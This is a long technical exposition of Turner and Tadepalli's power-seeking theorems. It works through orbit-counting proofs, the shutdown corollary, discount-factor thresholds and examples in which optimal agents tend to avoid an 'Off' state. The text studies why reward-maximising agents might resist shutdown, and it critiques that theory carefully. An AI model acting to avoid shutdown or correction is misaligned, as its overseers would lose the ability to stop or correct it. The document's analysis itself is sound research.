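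In the table, Off is best in rows 1 and 2, so k = 2. Swapping Off and R1 gives rows 3 and 4, and swapping Off and R2 gives rows 6 and 5. These pairs don't overlap, so n = 2 and, by the theorem, staying on is best in at least four rows. The table has exactly four. Turner and Tadepalli use the same pattern in Pac-Man, with utilities of 10 for dying to a ghost, 5 for eating a cherry and 0 for eating an apple. With 99 live states instead of two, the bound would be 99 to 1.

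Only whole copies count, so the bound is slightly loose. If there are two ways to be dead and 51 ways to be alive, 25 separate copies of the dead pair fit among the live states, with one state left over. The bound is then 25/26, or about 96.15% of each orbit. Turner conjectured in the post that the fraction would be 51/53, or about 96.23%. The conjecture holds when all 53 outcomes are single states with different rewards, because the highest reward falls on each state equally often in the orbit.

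These ratios depend on how finely the model divides each part of the world. If we split R2 into two terminal states that differ in some detail, staying on wins by 3 to 1 rather than 2 to 1. If we instead split Off into three terminal states, shutting down wins by 3 to 2. A commenter on the post raised this concern, and Turner agreed. In 2023 he wrote in a note at the top of the post that the result is correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because a reward function in training is a signal for adjusting a network, not the network's goal.

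### Rules other than maximising reward

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers agents that don't maximise anything. One of their rules takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers gives five separate batches, so the rule chooses B for five numbers and A for one. An agent that seeks the lowest reward in our table shuts down only in rows 4 and 6, so the count is again 4 to 2 in favour of staying on. A rule that always chooses A, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply.

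The second condition matters when designers can express only some reward functions. If they could express only rows 1 and 2, every swap of Off with a live state would produce a row outside the permitted set. The theorem would then not apply, and shutting down would be best for both permitted reward functions.

The result also depends on what the permutations rearrange. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose the agent has five possible actions at the start, and going down is the only way to avoid immediate death. If the agent picks the action with the highest reward, and we permute the rewards of actions, it chooses one of the four fatal actions in four out of five permutations. If we attach the rewards to later outcomes instead, most permutations favour going down, because the agent has to survive to reach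 most of those outcomes.

For a learning algorithm, retargetability also depends on competence. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room of the game. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards that depend only on the items the agent has collected at the end. Swapping the rewards for a key in the first room and a sword further on makes no difference to DQN, because it never finds the sword. If an algorithm can reach both, the swap can change which one the trained agent goes for.

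## The theorem on larger sets of cycles and its consequence for shutdown

The swap argument compares two sets of options and ignores the agent's other options, which always exist at Start. If we swap rewards so that going left is no longer best, shutting down may become best instead of going right, so the swap may not produce a reward function that favors going right. Theorem 6.13 of Turner and colleagues adds a condition that rules this out. Their result on shutdown follows from applying the theorem to a single terminal state.

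### What the theorem says

Let D and D′ be two sets of RSDs available from a given starting state. A set is optimal for a reward function if it contains an RSD with the highest average reward available from that state. Both sets can be optimal at once if their best members tie.

The theorem has two conditions:

- **Copy.** D contains a copy of D′, through some involution φ.
- **No shared states.** The non-dominated RSDs outside D and D′ give a share of zero to every state that appears in D or D′.

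If both conditions hold, then for most distributions over reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to be optimal. For single reward functions, this means that in every orbit, D is optimal without D′ at least as often as D′ is optimal without D. If D also contains a non-dominated RSD that is not part of the copy, the reverse statement is false.

(The paper words the no-shared-states condition as orthogonality. The entries of an RSD are never negative, so two RSDs have a dot product of zero only if no state has a positive share in both.)

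In the six-state graph, let D′ be the two RSDs on the left and D the three on the right. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns "always L1" into "always R1", and alternating on the left into alternating on the right. Both results are in D, so the copy condition holds. Alternating on the right is dominated, but that doesn't matter here. The only non-dominated RSD outside D and D′ is "always Off", which visits neither side. So going right is optimal at least as often as going left in every orbit. The reverse is false because "always R2" is non-dominated and not part of the copy.

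The paper calls D the "larger" set. The quotation marks are needed because "larger" here means that D contains a copy of the other set, and a set can have many more members than another without containing a copy of it.

### The proof

For a reward function R, let a(R) be the highest average reward available in D′, b(R) the highest in D, and c(R) the highest among the non-dominated RSDs outside both. At least one of the best RSDs is always non-dominated, so the highest average reward available from the starting state is the largest of these three numbers.

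Suppose D′ is optimal under R and D is not. Then a(R) is greater than b(R) and at least c(R). For example, R could assign 0.7 to Off, 0.9 to L1, 0.3 to L2, 0.4 to R1 and 0.1 to R2. Then a(R) = 0.9, b(R) = 0.4 and c(R) = 0.7, and the agent goes left. We need a permutation that makes D optimal and D′ not.

The involution φ may also move states outside D′ and its copy, so we restrict it to the states of D′ and of the copy and let it fix all others. (Turner and colleagues let φ act on all the states in D and D′. This isn't always a permutation, because φ might send a state of D that is not in the copy outside both sets. The narrower restriction repairs the step and doesn't affect the rest of the proof.) The copy condition then gives b(φ·R) ≥ a(R) and a(φ·R) ≤ b(R), as in the earlier comparison of two sets. The no-shared-states condition gives c(φ·R) = c(R), because φ doesn't change the reward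 of any state that the remaining RSDs visit.

Under φ·R, D therefore offers at least a(R), which is more than D′ now offers and no less than anything else offers, so D is optimal and D′ is not. In the example, the values after the swap are 0.9 for R1, 0.3 for R2, 0.4 for L1 and 0.1 for L2. Now a = 0.4, b = 0.9 and c = 0.7, so the agent goes right.

Each vote for D′ thus produces a different vote for D in the same orbit, so by the counting lemma D gets at least as many votes as D′. For a distribution over reward functions, the paper uses the same argument with the probability of being optimal in place of the vote.

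### Why the remaining options may not share states

The graph also shows what happens when the no-shared-states condition fails. It fails for "always L1" and "always R1" because alternating on the left also visits L1. The vote between them therefore need not be even, although each is a copy of the other. To keep the table short, suppose the agent can only stay at R1, stay at L1, or alternate between L1 and L2, and assign rewards of 3, 2 and 0 to the three states.

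| Row | R1 | L1 | L2 | Average from alternating | Best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Stay at R1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Stay at R1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | Stay at L1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | Stay at L1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | Stay at R1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Alternate |

Staying at R1 is optimal in three rows and staying at L1 is optimal in two. Swapping the rewards of L1 and R1 turns rows 1 and 2, where staying at R1 is optimal, into rows 3 and 4, where staying at L1 is optimal. The same swap turns row 5, where staying at R1 is also optimal, into row 6, where alternating is optimal because the higher reward in L1 raises the value of alternating as well as the value of staying at L1.

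### The shutdown corollary takes one swap

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single 1-cycle x, which could be Off. Let D′ contain only "always x" and let D contain every other RSD available from the starting state. Suppose the agent can be certain of reaching at least one other 1-cycle, y. Swapping x and y turns "always x" into "always y", which belongs to D, so the copy condition holds. The no-shared-states condition holds automatically because no RSD lies outside D and D′. Therefore, for most reward functions, some RSD other than "always x" is at least as likely to be optimal as "always x".

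The corollary requires only one other place where the agent can stay, not a copy of the environment's whole live part. The rest of the environment can have any structure, including reversible moves and long, overlapping loops.

With exactly one other 1-cycle, the corollary allows an even split between that cycle and shutdown. A third 1-cycle z, also reachable with certainty, makes the tendency strict, meaning that the reverse statement is false. The proof uses IID rewards from a continuous distribution. "Always z" is non-dominated and lies in D outside the copy, so there is a positive probability that it is the unique best RSD. This makes the optimum more likely to lie in D than at shutdown.

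For single reward functions, if there are two other 1-cycles, D contains two separate copies of "always x", so the alternatives win at least twice as many votes as "always x" in every orbit. If the rewards are not all equal, the alternatives also win at least one vote, because the orbit includes a reward function with the highest reward on y and a lower one on x. Ending up elsewhere therefore has a strict majority in every such orbit.

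Turner proves the general version in his thesis. If D′ is a set of m 1-cycles, and the agent can be certain of reaching any of n × m others, then in every orbit the votes for ending up outside D′ outnumber the votes for D′ by at least n to 1. If D′ contains only Off, and the others are L1, R1 and R2, the ratio is at least three to one.

### How often Off is best

If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, one can calculate by hand the probability that each of the five non-dominated RSDs is best, and so see how far the example exceeds that bound.

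Staying at L1 is best exactly when L1 has the highest of the five rewards that matter, which happens with probability 1/5. L2's reward matters because alternating would beat staying if L2 had a higher reward than L1.

Alternating on the left is best when L2 has a higher reward than L1 and their average, m, is higher than the rewards of Off, R1 and R2. For a given m, all three of those rewards are below m with probability m³. The expected value of m³ is 3/16. L2 has the higher reward half the time, whatever the value of m, so alternating on the left is best with probability 3/32.

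That leaves 1 − 1/5 − 3/32 = 113/160. R1, R2 and Off enter the comparison in the same way, so each gets a third of this, or 113/480.

| Where the agent ends up | Probability that this is best |
| --- | --- |
| Off | 113/480 (23.5%) |
| R1 | 113/480 (23.5%) |
| R2 | 113/480 (23.5%) |
| L1 | 96/480 (20.0%) |
| Alternating between L1 and L2 | 45/480 (9.4%) |

An average-optimal agent with a reward function drawn this way therefore avoids shutdown 76.5% of the time. Almost all of that 76.5% comes from the other 1-cycles. If we delete L2, Off is one of four 1-cycles and is best with probability 1/4, so the loop between L1 and L2 lowers Off's probability by only about 1.5 percentage points.

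If the agent can end up in Off or in any of k other 1-cycles, and there are no other non-dominated RSDs, Off is best when its reward is the highest of the k + 1. If rewards are IID from any continuous distribution, this happens with probability 1/(k + 1), which is 50% for k = 1, 10% for k = 9 and 1% for k = 99. Additional non-dominated RSDs can only lower this probability.

### From not staying to not entering

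The corollary applies equally to any single state we might want the agent to settle in, not only to shutdown. R1, for example, has the same probability as Off in the table. If R1 were a state in which the agent has finished its work and waits for instructions, the corollary would imply that average-optimal agents tend not to end up there either. If a designer picks one such state in advance and then draws the reward function at random, an average-optimal agent will usually end up somewhere else.

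Off is different because the agent can't leave it. Turner and colleagues point out that the corollary is about staying in a 1-cycle, and that an agent may enter one and move on. Their example is a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to idle in that particular spot for ever, but they may cross it any number of times. In the six-state graph, the agent ends up in R1 with probability 23.5%, but it enters R1 with probability 47.1%, because it also passes through R1 on its way to R2. For Off the two probabilities are the same, because an agent that enters a terminal state stays there. So if the agent tends not to end up in Off, it also tends not to enter it.

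This step from the corollary to shutdown is valid as long as a terminal state is the right model of shutdown. The agent tends to avoid shutdown because there are other cycles it can stay in. The irreversibility of Off only lets us turn a claim about where the agent ends up into a claim about what it chooses at Start.

Thorstad conflates 1-cycles with terminal states. He explains the result by saying that agents avoid 1-cycles because these foreclose options, and he describes 1-cycles as "states which can only transition into themselves", which is the definition of a terminal state. An agent at R1 can still go to R2 and come back, so R1 forecloses no options on the right-hand side, but the corollary still covers it.

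He also sets the corollary aside in a footnote, saying its mathematics is too demanding for his purposes. He relies instead on another result from the same paper, that one action is optimal at least as often as another if the visit distributions that follow it contain a copy of those that follow the other. This result holds at every discount factor, and so does the conclusion he draws from it, that going left is optimal at least as often as shutting down.

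That doesn't follow in the environment he is discussing, which is Turner and colleagues' original graph. Each side of that graph has an extra entry state where the agent can't stay, so an agent that goes left needs at least two steps to reach its final state, while an agent that shuts down needs one. Visit distributions reflect that delay, so no relabelling of states turns the path to shutdown into a path on the left.

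The conclusion fails along with the condition. Give one state a reward of 0 and all the others 1. If the 0 falls on the left entry state, or on the one left-hand state where the agent can stay, shutting down is optimal and going left is not. The opposite happens only if the 0 falls on the shutdown state. Shutting down therefore wins this orbit by two votes to one, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Under average reward the entry state no longer matters and the vote is one to one, which is what the theorem allows. (In the six-state version, L1 is one step from Start, just as Off is, and Thorstad's inference goes through.)

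The corollary is important because RSDs discard delays, so a result about them applies to many more environments than a result about visit distributions. In a 2021 episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Turner called the matching of visit distributions "a pretty delicate graphical requirement" and said the version for average reward was a good bit easier to apply.

### Pac-Man

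Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with Pac-Man. They keep the rules for how the player and ghosts move, but let the reward function vary instead of using the game's score. In the position they consider, a ghost will catch the player if the player goes left, and the game will then enter a "game over" state that shows the final board and never changes. The other directions lead to thousands of RSDs, many of them 1-cycles. By the corollary, average-optimal policies tend not to end in this particular "game over" state. Going left leads only to that state, so they tend not to go left.

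Turner described one of the swaps on AXRP. If an objective favours being killed by this ghost, swapping the reward for that ending with the reward for dying on level 53 produces an objective that favours staying alive, at least until level 53.

As the swap suggests, many of the endings that outnumber this death are other deaths. The corollary compares one "game over" screen with everything else the agent could end up doing, and it applies in the same way to each later screen. It gives a reason not to die now, but an agent that avoids this death may still be heading for one on a later level.

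The argument also depends on what the screen shows. Filan asked what happens if every death leads to the same screen, showing only the words "game over". Turner answered that average-optimal policies would then not necessarily tend towards staying alive. Filan replied that this made such policies look like a bad model of what smart agents would do. Turner agreed and suggested looking instead at agents with a discount factor slightly below 1.

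Although a result about one move doesn't directly cover the agent's other moves, Turner argues in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* that the same count often applies to them too. If Off is strictly worse than another available ending, it is just as bad later on, so the agent should try to avoid it whatever situation it is in.

This holds only if the agent can still reach the better ending. Suppose we add an arrow from L1 to Off, and give R2 a reward of 1, Off 0.6 and every other state 0. At Start, Off is strictly worse than R2. But an agent that ends up at L1 can no longer reach R2, so its best option is to shut down.

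### Cycles count, states do not

The corollary requires another state in which the agent can stay, and an environment can have many live states without having one. This explains Turner's answer about the single "game over" screen.

Suppose the agent at Start can either shut down or enter a loop of L live states, which it must then go round forever in one direction without stopping. The only two RSDs are "always Off" and an equal share of 1/L for each state in the loop. Suppose also that, ignoring Start, one state has a reward of 0 and the others have a reward of 1. If Off has the 0, the loop's average reward is 1 and staying on is optimal. If a state in the loop has the 0, the loop's average is 1 − 1/L, while Off gives 1, so shutting down is optimal. Shutting down is therefore optimal for L of the L + 1 reward functions in this orbit, or 1,000 of 1,001 when the loop has a thousand states.

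This follows directly from the definitions and contradicts nothing in the paper. For a loop of two or more states, no permutation turns "always Off" into the loop's RSD, because the first has a single positive entry and the second has L of them. Nor does it show a general tendency towards shutdown. If we instead give one state a reward of 1 and the others 0, the loop wins by L votes to one. Neither option is at least as good as the other for most reward functions. If each reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, the chance that Off beats the loop's average is exactly one half, however long the loop is. (Replacing every reward r by 1 − r reverses the comparison without changing the probabilities.)

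Now suppose the agent can stay in one of the live states. With a single 0 among the rewards, shutting down is strictly better only if the 0 falls on that state, because otherwise the agent can stay there and earn 1 per step, which Off can't exceed. Staying on is strictly better if the 0 falls on Off. Shutdown was strictly better for L placements of the 0 and staying on for one, but now each is strictly better for one. If the agent can stay in a second live state, shutting down is never strictly better in this orbit. Having two states the agent can stay in therefore adds more to the tendency to avoid shutdown than having a thousand it can only pass through.

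Chance can have the same effect as a loop. Suppose the alternative to Off is a coin toss that sends the agent to one of two terminal states. The RSD then puts half its weight on each state, as it would for a loop of two states, so the votes are the same. This is why the corollary requires a second 1-cycle that the agent can reach with certainty. Turner and colleagues acknowledge more generally that irregular randomness in an environment can make the theorem's similarity condition hard to satisfy.

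Loops are of some use because Theorem 6.13 can match them with other loops of the same length, but it can match a lone terminal state only with another single state.

### Forks in the road

The theorem describes where average-optimal agents tend to end up, which isn't always enough to determine what they will do next. It is enough for Off, because only one action leads there and that action leads nowhere else. Turner and colleagues describe a more general case where it is enough, which they call a fork in the road. One action leads to a set of RSDs, another leads to a disjoint set, and the first set contains a copy of the second. Average-optimal agents then tend to choose the first action over the second. If there are other branches, the theorem also requires their non-dominated RSDs to avoid the states visited by the RSDs in these two sets.

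Start is a fork of this kind. The right contains a copy of the left, and the left contains a copy of Off, as swapping Off and L1 shows. In the uniform example, the right is best with probability 47.1%, the left with 29.4% and Off with 23.5%.

At a fork, the favoured action also tends to lead to more "power", in a sense that Turner and colleagues define. Their measure, POWER, is the average over reward functions of the optimal value from a state, with a correction:

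POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[v(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In that limit, POWER is the expected average reward of the best RSD available from s. Under uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 for Off, 7/12 for L1 and 2/3 for R1. These values are in the same order as the probabilities.

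### More power, but less often optimal

Away from forks, the action that leads to the state with more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In an example from an appendix to the paper, the agent chooses between going north and north-east. Under uniform IID rewards, and in the limit as γ approaches 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to one with 2/3. But going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

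A graph with four states reproduces these numbers. From the first state, north leads to X and north-east leads to Y. At X, the agent can stay or move to Y. At Y, it can stay or move to Z, which is terminal. From X, the agent can end up in any of three states, and the expected maximum of three uniform draws is 3/4. From Y, it can end up in only two, and the expected maximum is 2/3.

But although north gives the agent an extra option, it is the best move only if X has the highest of the three rewards. For two thirds of reward functions, Y or Z has the highest reward, and going through X delays the agent by a step, during which it collects X's lower reward. On AXRP, Turner compared this to someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Taking a moment to upgrade the teleporter would add that spot, but most people want to be somewhere else and would go there at once.

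"Optimal" here means optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, which Turner's thesis calls Blackwell optimality. An agent that maximises only average reward can go north through X and still reach Y and Z afterwards, so north is always average-optimal. The environment is not a counterexample to Theorem 6.13, and it is not a fork, because Y and Z are available whichever way the agent goes.

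Turner and colleagues use this example to reject the idea that optimal policies seek POWER by definition. Going north leads to at least as much POWER as going north-east for most distributions over reward functions, but it is not at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions. They attribute the difference to averaging. POWER depends on the mean optimal value, so a few reward functions with very high optimal values can raise it, whereas the probability of being optimal gives each reward function the same weight regardless of how much value is at stake.

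The shutdown result comes from counting the reward functions for which each ending is best. Off has less POWER than the states on either side, but the corollary doesn't use this fact, so it still holds even if there are examples in which optimal agents don't tend to choose the state with more POWER.

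## How close to one the discount factor must be

The shutdown theorem uses average reward per step, which ignores everything the agent collects before it reaches its final cycle. An agent with a discount factor below 1 still gives those early rewards some weight. Turner and colleagues left the link between average and discounted reward to future work, but short arguments establish most of it. If a reward function has a single best RSD, every sufficiently farsighted optimal agent ends up in that RSD. How farsighted the agent must be depends on the reward function, and no single discount factor below 1 is high enough for every such function.

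### A threshold for each reward function

Suppose that, for a given reward function and starting state, one RSD has a higher average reward than any other, and let Δ be the gap between it and the second best. As γ approaches 1, each policy's discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, approaches its average reward. There are only finitely many lookup-table policies, so once γ is close enough to 1, all these products lie within Δ/3 of their limits. Any policy that leads to the best RSD then has a higher discounted value than every policy that leads elsewhere, so all optimal policies lead to the best RSD.

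In a deterministic MDP one can calculate a threshold that is certain to be high enough. Suppose there are N states and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. A policy with average reward g would be worth g/(1 − γ) if it earned exactly g at every step. Its actual value differs from this by at most N. Each state on the way to the cycle adds or subtracts at most 1, and in a cycle of k states the running surplus over g never exceeds k/4 in either direction and returns to zero after each lap. The best RSD therefore wins if Δ/(1 − γ) is greater than 2N, or equivalently if

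γ > 1 − Δ/(2N).

With a reward of 1 in R2, 0.6 in Off and 0 elsewhere, the six-state graph has Δ = 0.4 and N = 6, so any γ above 0.967 is enough. The true threshold is 0.6, so the bound can be much higher than necessary. The bound also depends on the range of the rewards. If R1 has a reward of −1,000, the agent passes through it to reach R2 only if γ is above 1 − 0.4/1,001, or about 0.9996.

Raising the discount factor γ past the threshold can make shutdown optimal. Suppose the only alternative to Off gives a reward of 1 for one step and 0.5 at every later step, while Off gives 0.6 at every step. Staying on is optimal for γ below 0.8 and shutting down is optimal above it, because the early reward of 1 no longer makes up for the lower long-run average.

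### Average-optimal and Blackwell-optimal policies

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. For any two policies, the difference between their values from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it is either always zero or zero at only finitely many discount factors. Turner and colleagues put the limit at 2N − 1 for N states. Above the largest of these discount factors across all pairs of policies and all states, the set of optimal policies no longer changes.

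As the discount factor γ rises toward one, the agent's preference between two paths can switch more than once before it settles. Suppose one path gives rewards of 0.2, 0 and 0.5 in its first three steps, another gives 0, 0.65 and 0, and neither gives any reward afterwards. The first path is better for γ below 0.5, the second is better between 0.5 and 0.8, and the first is better again above 0.8. So we can't infer an agent's choice at γ = 0.9 from its choice at 0.7.

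Both of these paths have an average reward of zero, so an average-optimal agent may take either, while a Blackwell-optimal agent must take the first. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal, because a policy with a lower average reward than another from some state also has a lower discounted return from that state once γ is close enough to 1. An average-optimal policy need not be Blackwell-optimal, because two policies can have the same long-run average but collect different rewards along the way.

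Such ties matter for shutdown. In one example, the agent at Start can either move to Off or enter a corridor of ten states. It must go through the corridor one state at a time, and at the end it chooses between two terminal states, E1 and E2, which represent two ways of staying on.

If only the first corridor state has a reward, every policy has an average reward of zero, so all policies are average-optimal. This reward function therefore counts for neither side in the shutdown theorem. But an agent with any γ between 0 and 1 enters the corridor, because it collects the reward once there and would get nothing from Off.

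The opposite case, where one of the thirteen states other than Start has a reward of 0 and the other twelve have a reward of 1, is more awkward for the theorem.

| Where the 0 falls | Average reward favours | An agent with γ between 0 and 1 favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off (1 case) | Staying on | Staying on |
| A corridor state (10 cases) | Neither | Shutting down |
| E1 or E2 (2 cases) | Neither | Neither |

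Under average reward, one reward function in this orbit favors staying on and none favors shutting down. Under discounting, ten favor shutting down and one favors staying on, however close γ is to 1. The environment satisfies the conditions of the shutdown corollary because the agent can reach two other 1-cycles with certainty. The corollary would therefore be false if one only replaced "average-optimal" with "Blackwell-optimal".

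### No discount factor works for every reward function

At any particular γ, a near-tie can cause the same problem as an exact tie, so excluding ties does not avoid it. Suppose that in the six-state graph R2 has a reward of 1, Off has a reward of 1 − ε, and every other state has a reward of 0. R2 has the best long-run average for every positive ε, but the agent goes there only if γ is above 1 − ε. For example, an agent with γ = 0.999 shuts down if ε = 0.0005.

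Near-ties between rewards can also reverse the majority in an orbit, so that shutting down is optimal in most arrangements. This happens in the corridor example at γ = 0.999 when one of the thirteen states has a reward of 0 and the others have different rewards between 0.9995 and 1. If the 0 falls in the corridor, the agent loses more reward by passing through that state than it could gain by reaching the better of E1 and E2, so shutting down is optimal. The 0 falls in the corridor in ten of every thirteen arrangements. Under average reward, Off is best in exactly a third of the arrangements, because only the order of the rewards at Off, E1 and E2 matters.

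Since the orbit is finite and none of its reward functions has a tie for the best ending, a single threshold for γ works for all of them. Above it, each ending is optimal for the same number of reward functions under discounting as under average reward. But the threshold moves closer to 1 as the twelve rewards get closer together. For any fixed γ below 1, there is an orbit without ties in which most reward functions make shutting down optimal.

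A construction in Turner and colleagues' appendix makes a related point about single goals. Take any reward function R, with best values v at discount factor γ, and let γ* be another discount factor between 0 and 1. In a deterministic MDP, define a new reward function by

R′(s) = v(s) − γ* × (the largest v among the states the agent can reach in one step).

The Bellman equation for R′ at γ* then has the same solution v, so exactly the same policies are optimal. For example, at γ = 0.5, an agent with rewards of 1 in R2, 0.6 in Off and 0 elsewhere shuts down. An agent with γ = 0.99 also shuts down under the constructed rewards of 0.012 in Off, 0.02 in R2 and −0.98 in R1. The penalty for entering R1 now makes the agent prefer Off, as impatience did before.

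Raising γ from one value below 1 to another therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of optimal behaviour. It can only change how many reward functions lead to each pattern, and any claim about a tendency depends on how one counts or weights those functions.

### Random rewards

If we draw the reward function from a continuous distribution, the probability of a tie is zero. Two different RSDs have the same average reward only if the rewards satisfy a particular linear equation, and the set of reward functions that satisfy it has zero volume. Each pair of RSDs therefore ties with probability zero, and there are only finitely many pairs.

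Almost every reward function drawn in this way has a single best RSD and its own threshold. As γ approaches 1, the probability that γ exceeds the drawn function's threshold also approaches 1. The probability that a discounting agent ends up in a given set of RSDs therefore approaches the probability that this set is average-optimal. For continuous distributions, the published theorem's inequalities also hold for these limiting probabilities, and in this sense the theorem applies to farsighted discounting agents.

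If one probability is strictly larger than another in the limit as γ approaches 1, it is also larger for all γ close enough to 1. Each orbit of distributions is finite, so a single threshold for γ works for every strict inequality in the orbit. But if two probabilities are equal in the limit, either one may be larger at every γ below 1.

Turner and colleagues prove that the probability of a set of visit distributions being optimal has a limit as γ approaches 1, for any distribution over reward functions, continuous or not. With ties, that limit can be lower than the probability under average reward, as in the corridor with a single 0. In an early draft of their paper, they asked whether the ranking of these probabilities eventually stops changing as γ rises. They conjectured that under a continuous IID distribution, two visit distributions are equally likely to be optimal either at every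 γ or at only finitely many values of it, which would imply that the ranking does stop changing.

### How much a delay matters

The corridor also shows how far an agent with an ordinary discount factor can be from the limit. Suppose the corridor has n states, each with a reward of 0, and leads to k terminal states instead of two. Let the rewards of Off and those k terminal states be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

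Let U be the reward of Off and M the highest reward among the live endings. The agent reaches Off after one step and a live ending n steps later, so shutting down is optimal if U is greater than γⁿM. A uniform draw exceeds any number x between 0 and 1 with probability 1 − x, and the expected value of M is k/(k + 1). The probability that shutting down is optimal is therefore

1 − γⁿ × k/(k + 1).

The middle column below gives this probability for ten corridor states and two live endings. For the last column, we also draw the corridor states' rewards uniformly instead of fixing them at 0.

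| γ | Corridor pays nothing | Corridor rewards are also uniform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 76.8% | 44.2% |
| 0.99 | 39.7% | 34.9% |
| 0.999 | 34.0% | 33.5% |
| Limit | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If the corridor gives no reward, an agent with γ = 0.9 usually shuts down, even though average reward favours staying on by two to one. Coming within one percentage point of the limit requires a γ of about 0.9985, or about 0.999985 for a corridor of a thousand states.

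Adding live endings makes avoiding shutdown more likely to be optimal, but only up to a point, because M can't exceed 1. If γⁿ is below one half, shutting down is optimal more often than not, however many live endings there are. γⁿ falls below one half once the corridor has 7 states at γ = 0.9, 69 at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. With a single live ending, shutting down is more likely to be optimal at every γ below 1, and the two options become equally likely as γ approaches 1.

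These figures depend heavily on the corridor paying nothing, since 0 is the lowest reward in the range. If the corridor's rewards are uniform too, going through it is worth a weighted average of rewards that still lies between 0 and 1. The corridor, with a mean reward of one half, gets a weight of 1 − γⁿ, and M gets a weight of γⁿ. Shutting down is then optimal with probability

1/2 − γⁿ × (k − 1)/(2(k + 1)),

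which never exceeds one half. In this case the delay only dilutes the advantage of having several endings to choose from. What made shutdown the usual choice in the first case was that staying on required ten steps of the worst possible reward.

The discount factor matters less in the six-state graph, where delays are much shorter. With independent uniform rewards in every state, Off is best with probability 33.3% as γ approaches 0, 29.1% at γ = 0.5, 24.8% at γ = 0.9 and 23.5% as γ approaches 1.

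### How the claim changed between versions

The published theorem covers a broader range of reward distributions than its predecessors, but its result about discounting is weaker. An early draft, "Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power", dealt with deterministic environments and IID rewards from a continuous, bounded distribution. It proved that in the limit as γ approaches 1, agents tend to gain access to many terminal states.

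Turner's 2020 post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* quotes a passage from that draft about an agent that will be shut down unless it takes preventive action. The passage concludes that prevention is optimal for a wide range of goals, "no matter how complex the preventative action". This is true in the limit as γ approaches 1, because γⁿ also approaches 1 for any fixed number of steps n, but it can be false at a fixed discount factor. For example, if prevention takes ten unrewarded steps and leads to two live endings, it is optimal at γ = 0.9 for only 23% of the uniform draws.

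A later draft replaced terminal states with recurrent state distributions (RSDs), so the result also covered longer cycles and random transitions. The draft still assumed IID rewards. It stated its theorem for γ = 1 but defined the probability of being optimal there as the limit as γ approaches 1 from below, so the result concerned agents with γ close enough to 1.

The NeurIPS version allows any distribution over reward functions, including ones that give ties positive probability, and states the theorem on RSDs for average reward. Under average reward a tie counts for neither side, so reward functions like the ones with a single 0 in the corridor do not invalidate the theorem. However, the theorem does not determine which side an agent prefers in those cases, even though an agent that discounts at all still has a preference.

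In his post, Turner called infinite farsightedness "a pretty unrealistic assumption" and instead looked for results that hold at ordinary discount factors. In his example, Frank chooses between red, blue and green gems, each of which leads to further choices. The earlier theorems covered only discount factors near 0, where Frank is equally likely to pick each gem, and near 1, where he is equally likely to end up in each terminal state.

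The blue gem leads to a copy of every option the red gems offer, along with some others. With IID rewards, the blue gem is therefore strictly more likely to be optimal at every γ between 0 and 1. Comparing the graphs in this way avoids calculating the probabilities directly, which would mean solving a large system of inequalities.

But when γ is below 1, the copy must include the paths as well as the places they lead to. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* notes that the paths need not match in the limit. The requirement restricts Turner's intuitive argument for staying active, that the agent "could still shut down later". Under average reward, shutting down later is as good as shutting down now. At γ below 1, the two have different visit distributions, so the option to shut down later is not a copy of the option to shut down immediately.

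Unlike the six-state graph, the corridor contains no copy of the path to Off, because Off is one step away and the corridor's endings are eleven steps away.

Turner also reported that he had relaxed his original assumptions of farsightedness, deterministic transitions and a next state that depends only on the present one. He still assumed optimality and a finite, fully observable environment. The post originally included proof sketches for rewards that were not IID. He later removed them, explaining that the actual theorems looked different from what he had expected, and referred readers to a revised account from 2021.

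## Irreversible choices and the environments that qualify

An average-optimal agent's choice at Start follows from where it tends to end up, because it can't return to Start. But in many environments the agent can undo most of its moves, and in others it ends up in the same place whatever it does.

### When the agent can undo every move

Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other. Every state then has the same RSDs, because the agent can walk to the best cycle from anywhere. An agent that maximises average reward can make any move it likes, come back, and go on to the best cycle, since a detour of finite length doesn't change the average. The limit therefore gives it no reason to prefer one move now. (A lookup-table policy can't return to a state and choose differently the second time, so it may have to make a particular move first. A policy with memory can take the detour and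 earn the same average.)

The theorem still holds in such an environment, but it doesn't determine which states the agent visits on the way. The robot, for example, may cross the centre of a room without settling there. Switching the robot off is different because it can't resume its journey afterwards.

To compare the two cases, we add an arrow from Off back to Start, which turns shutdown into a pause the agent can end. As before, R2 has a reward of 1, Off has 0.6 and the other states have 0. The table shows how much discounted value an agent at Start loses if someone sends it to Off when it would have gone right.

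| γ | Loss if Off is permanent | Loss if the agent can return after one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 38.6 | 1.36 |
| 0.999 | 398.6 | 1.40 |

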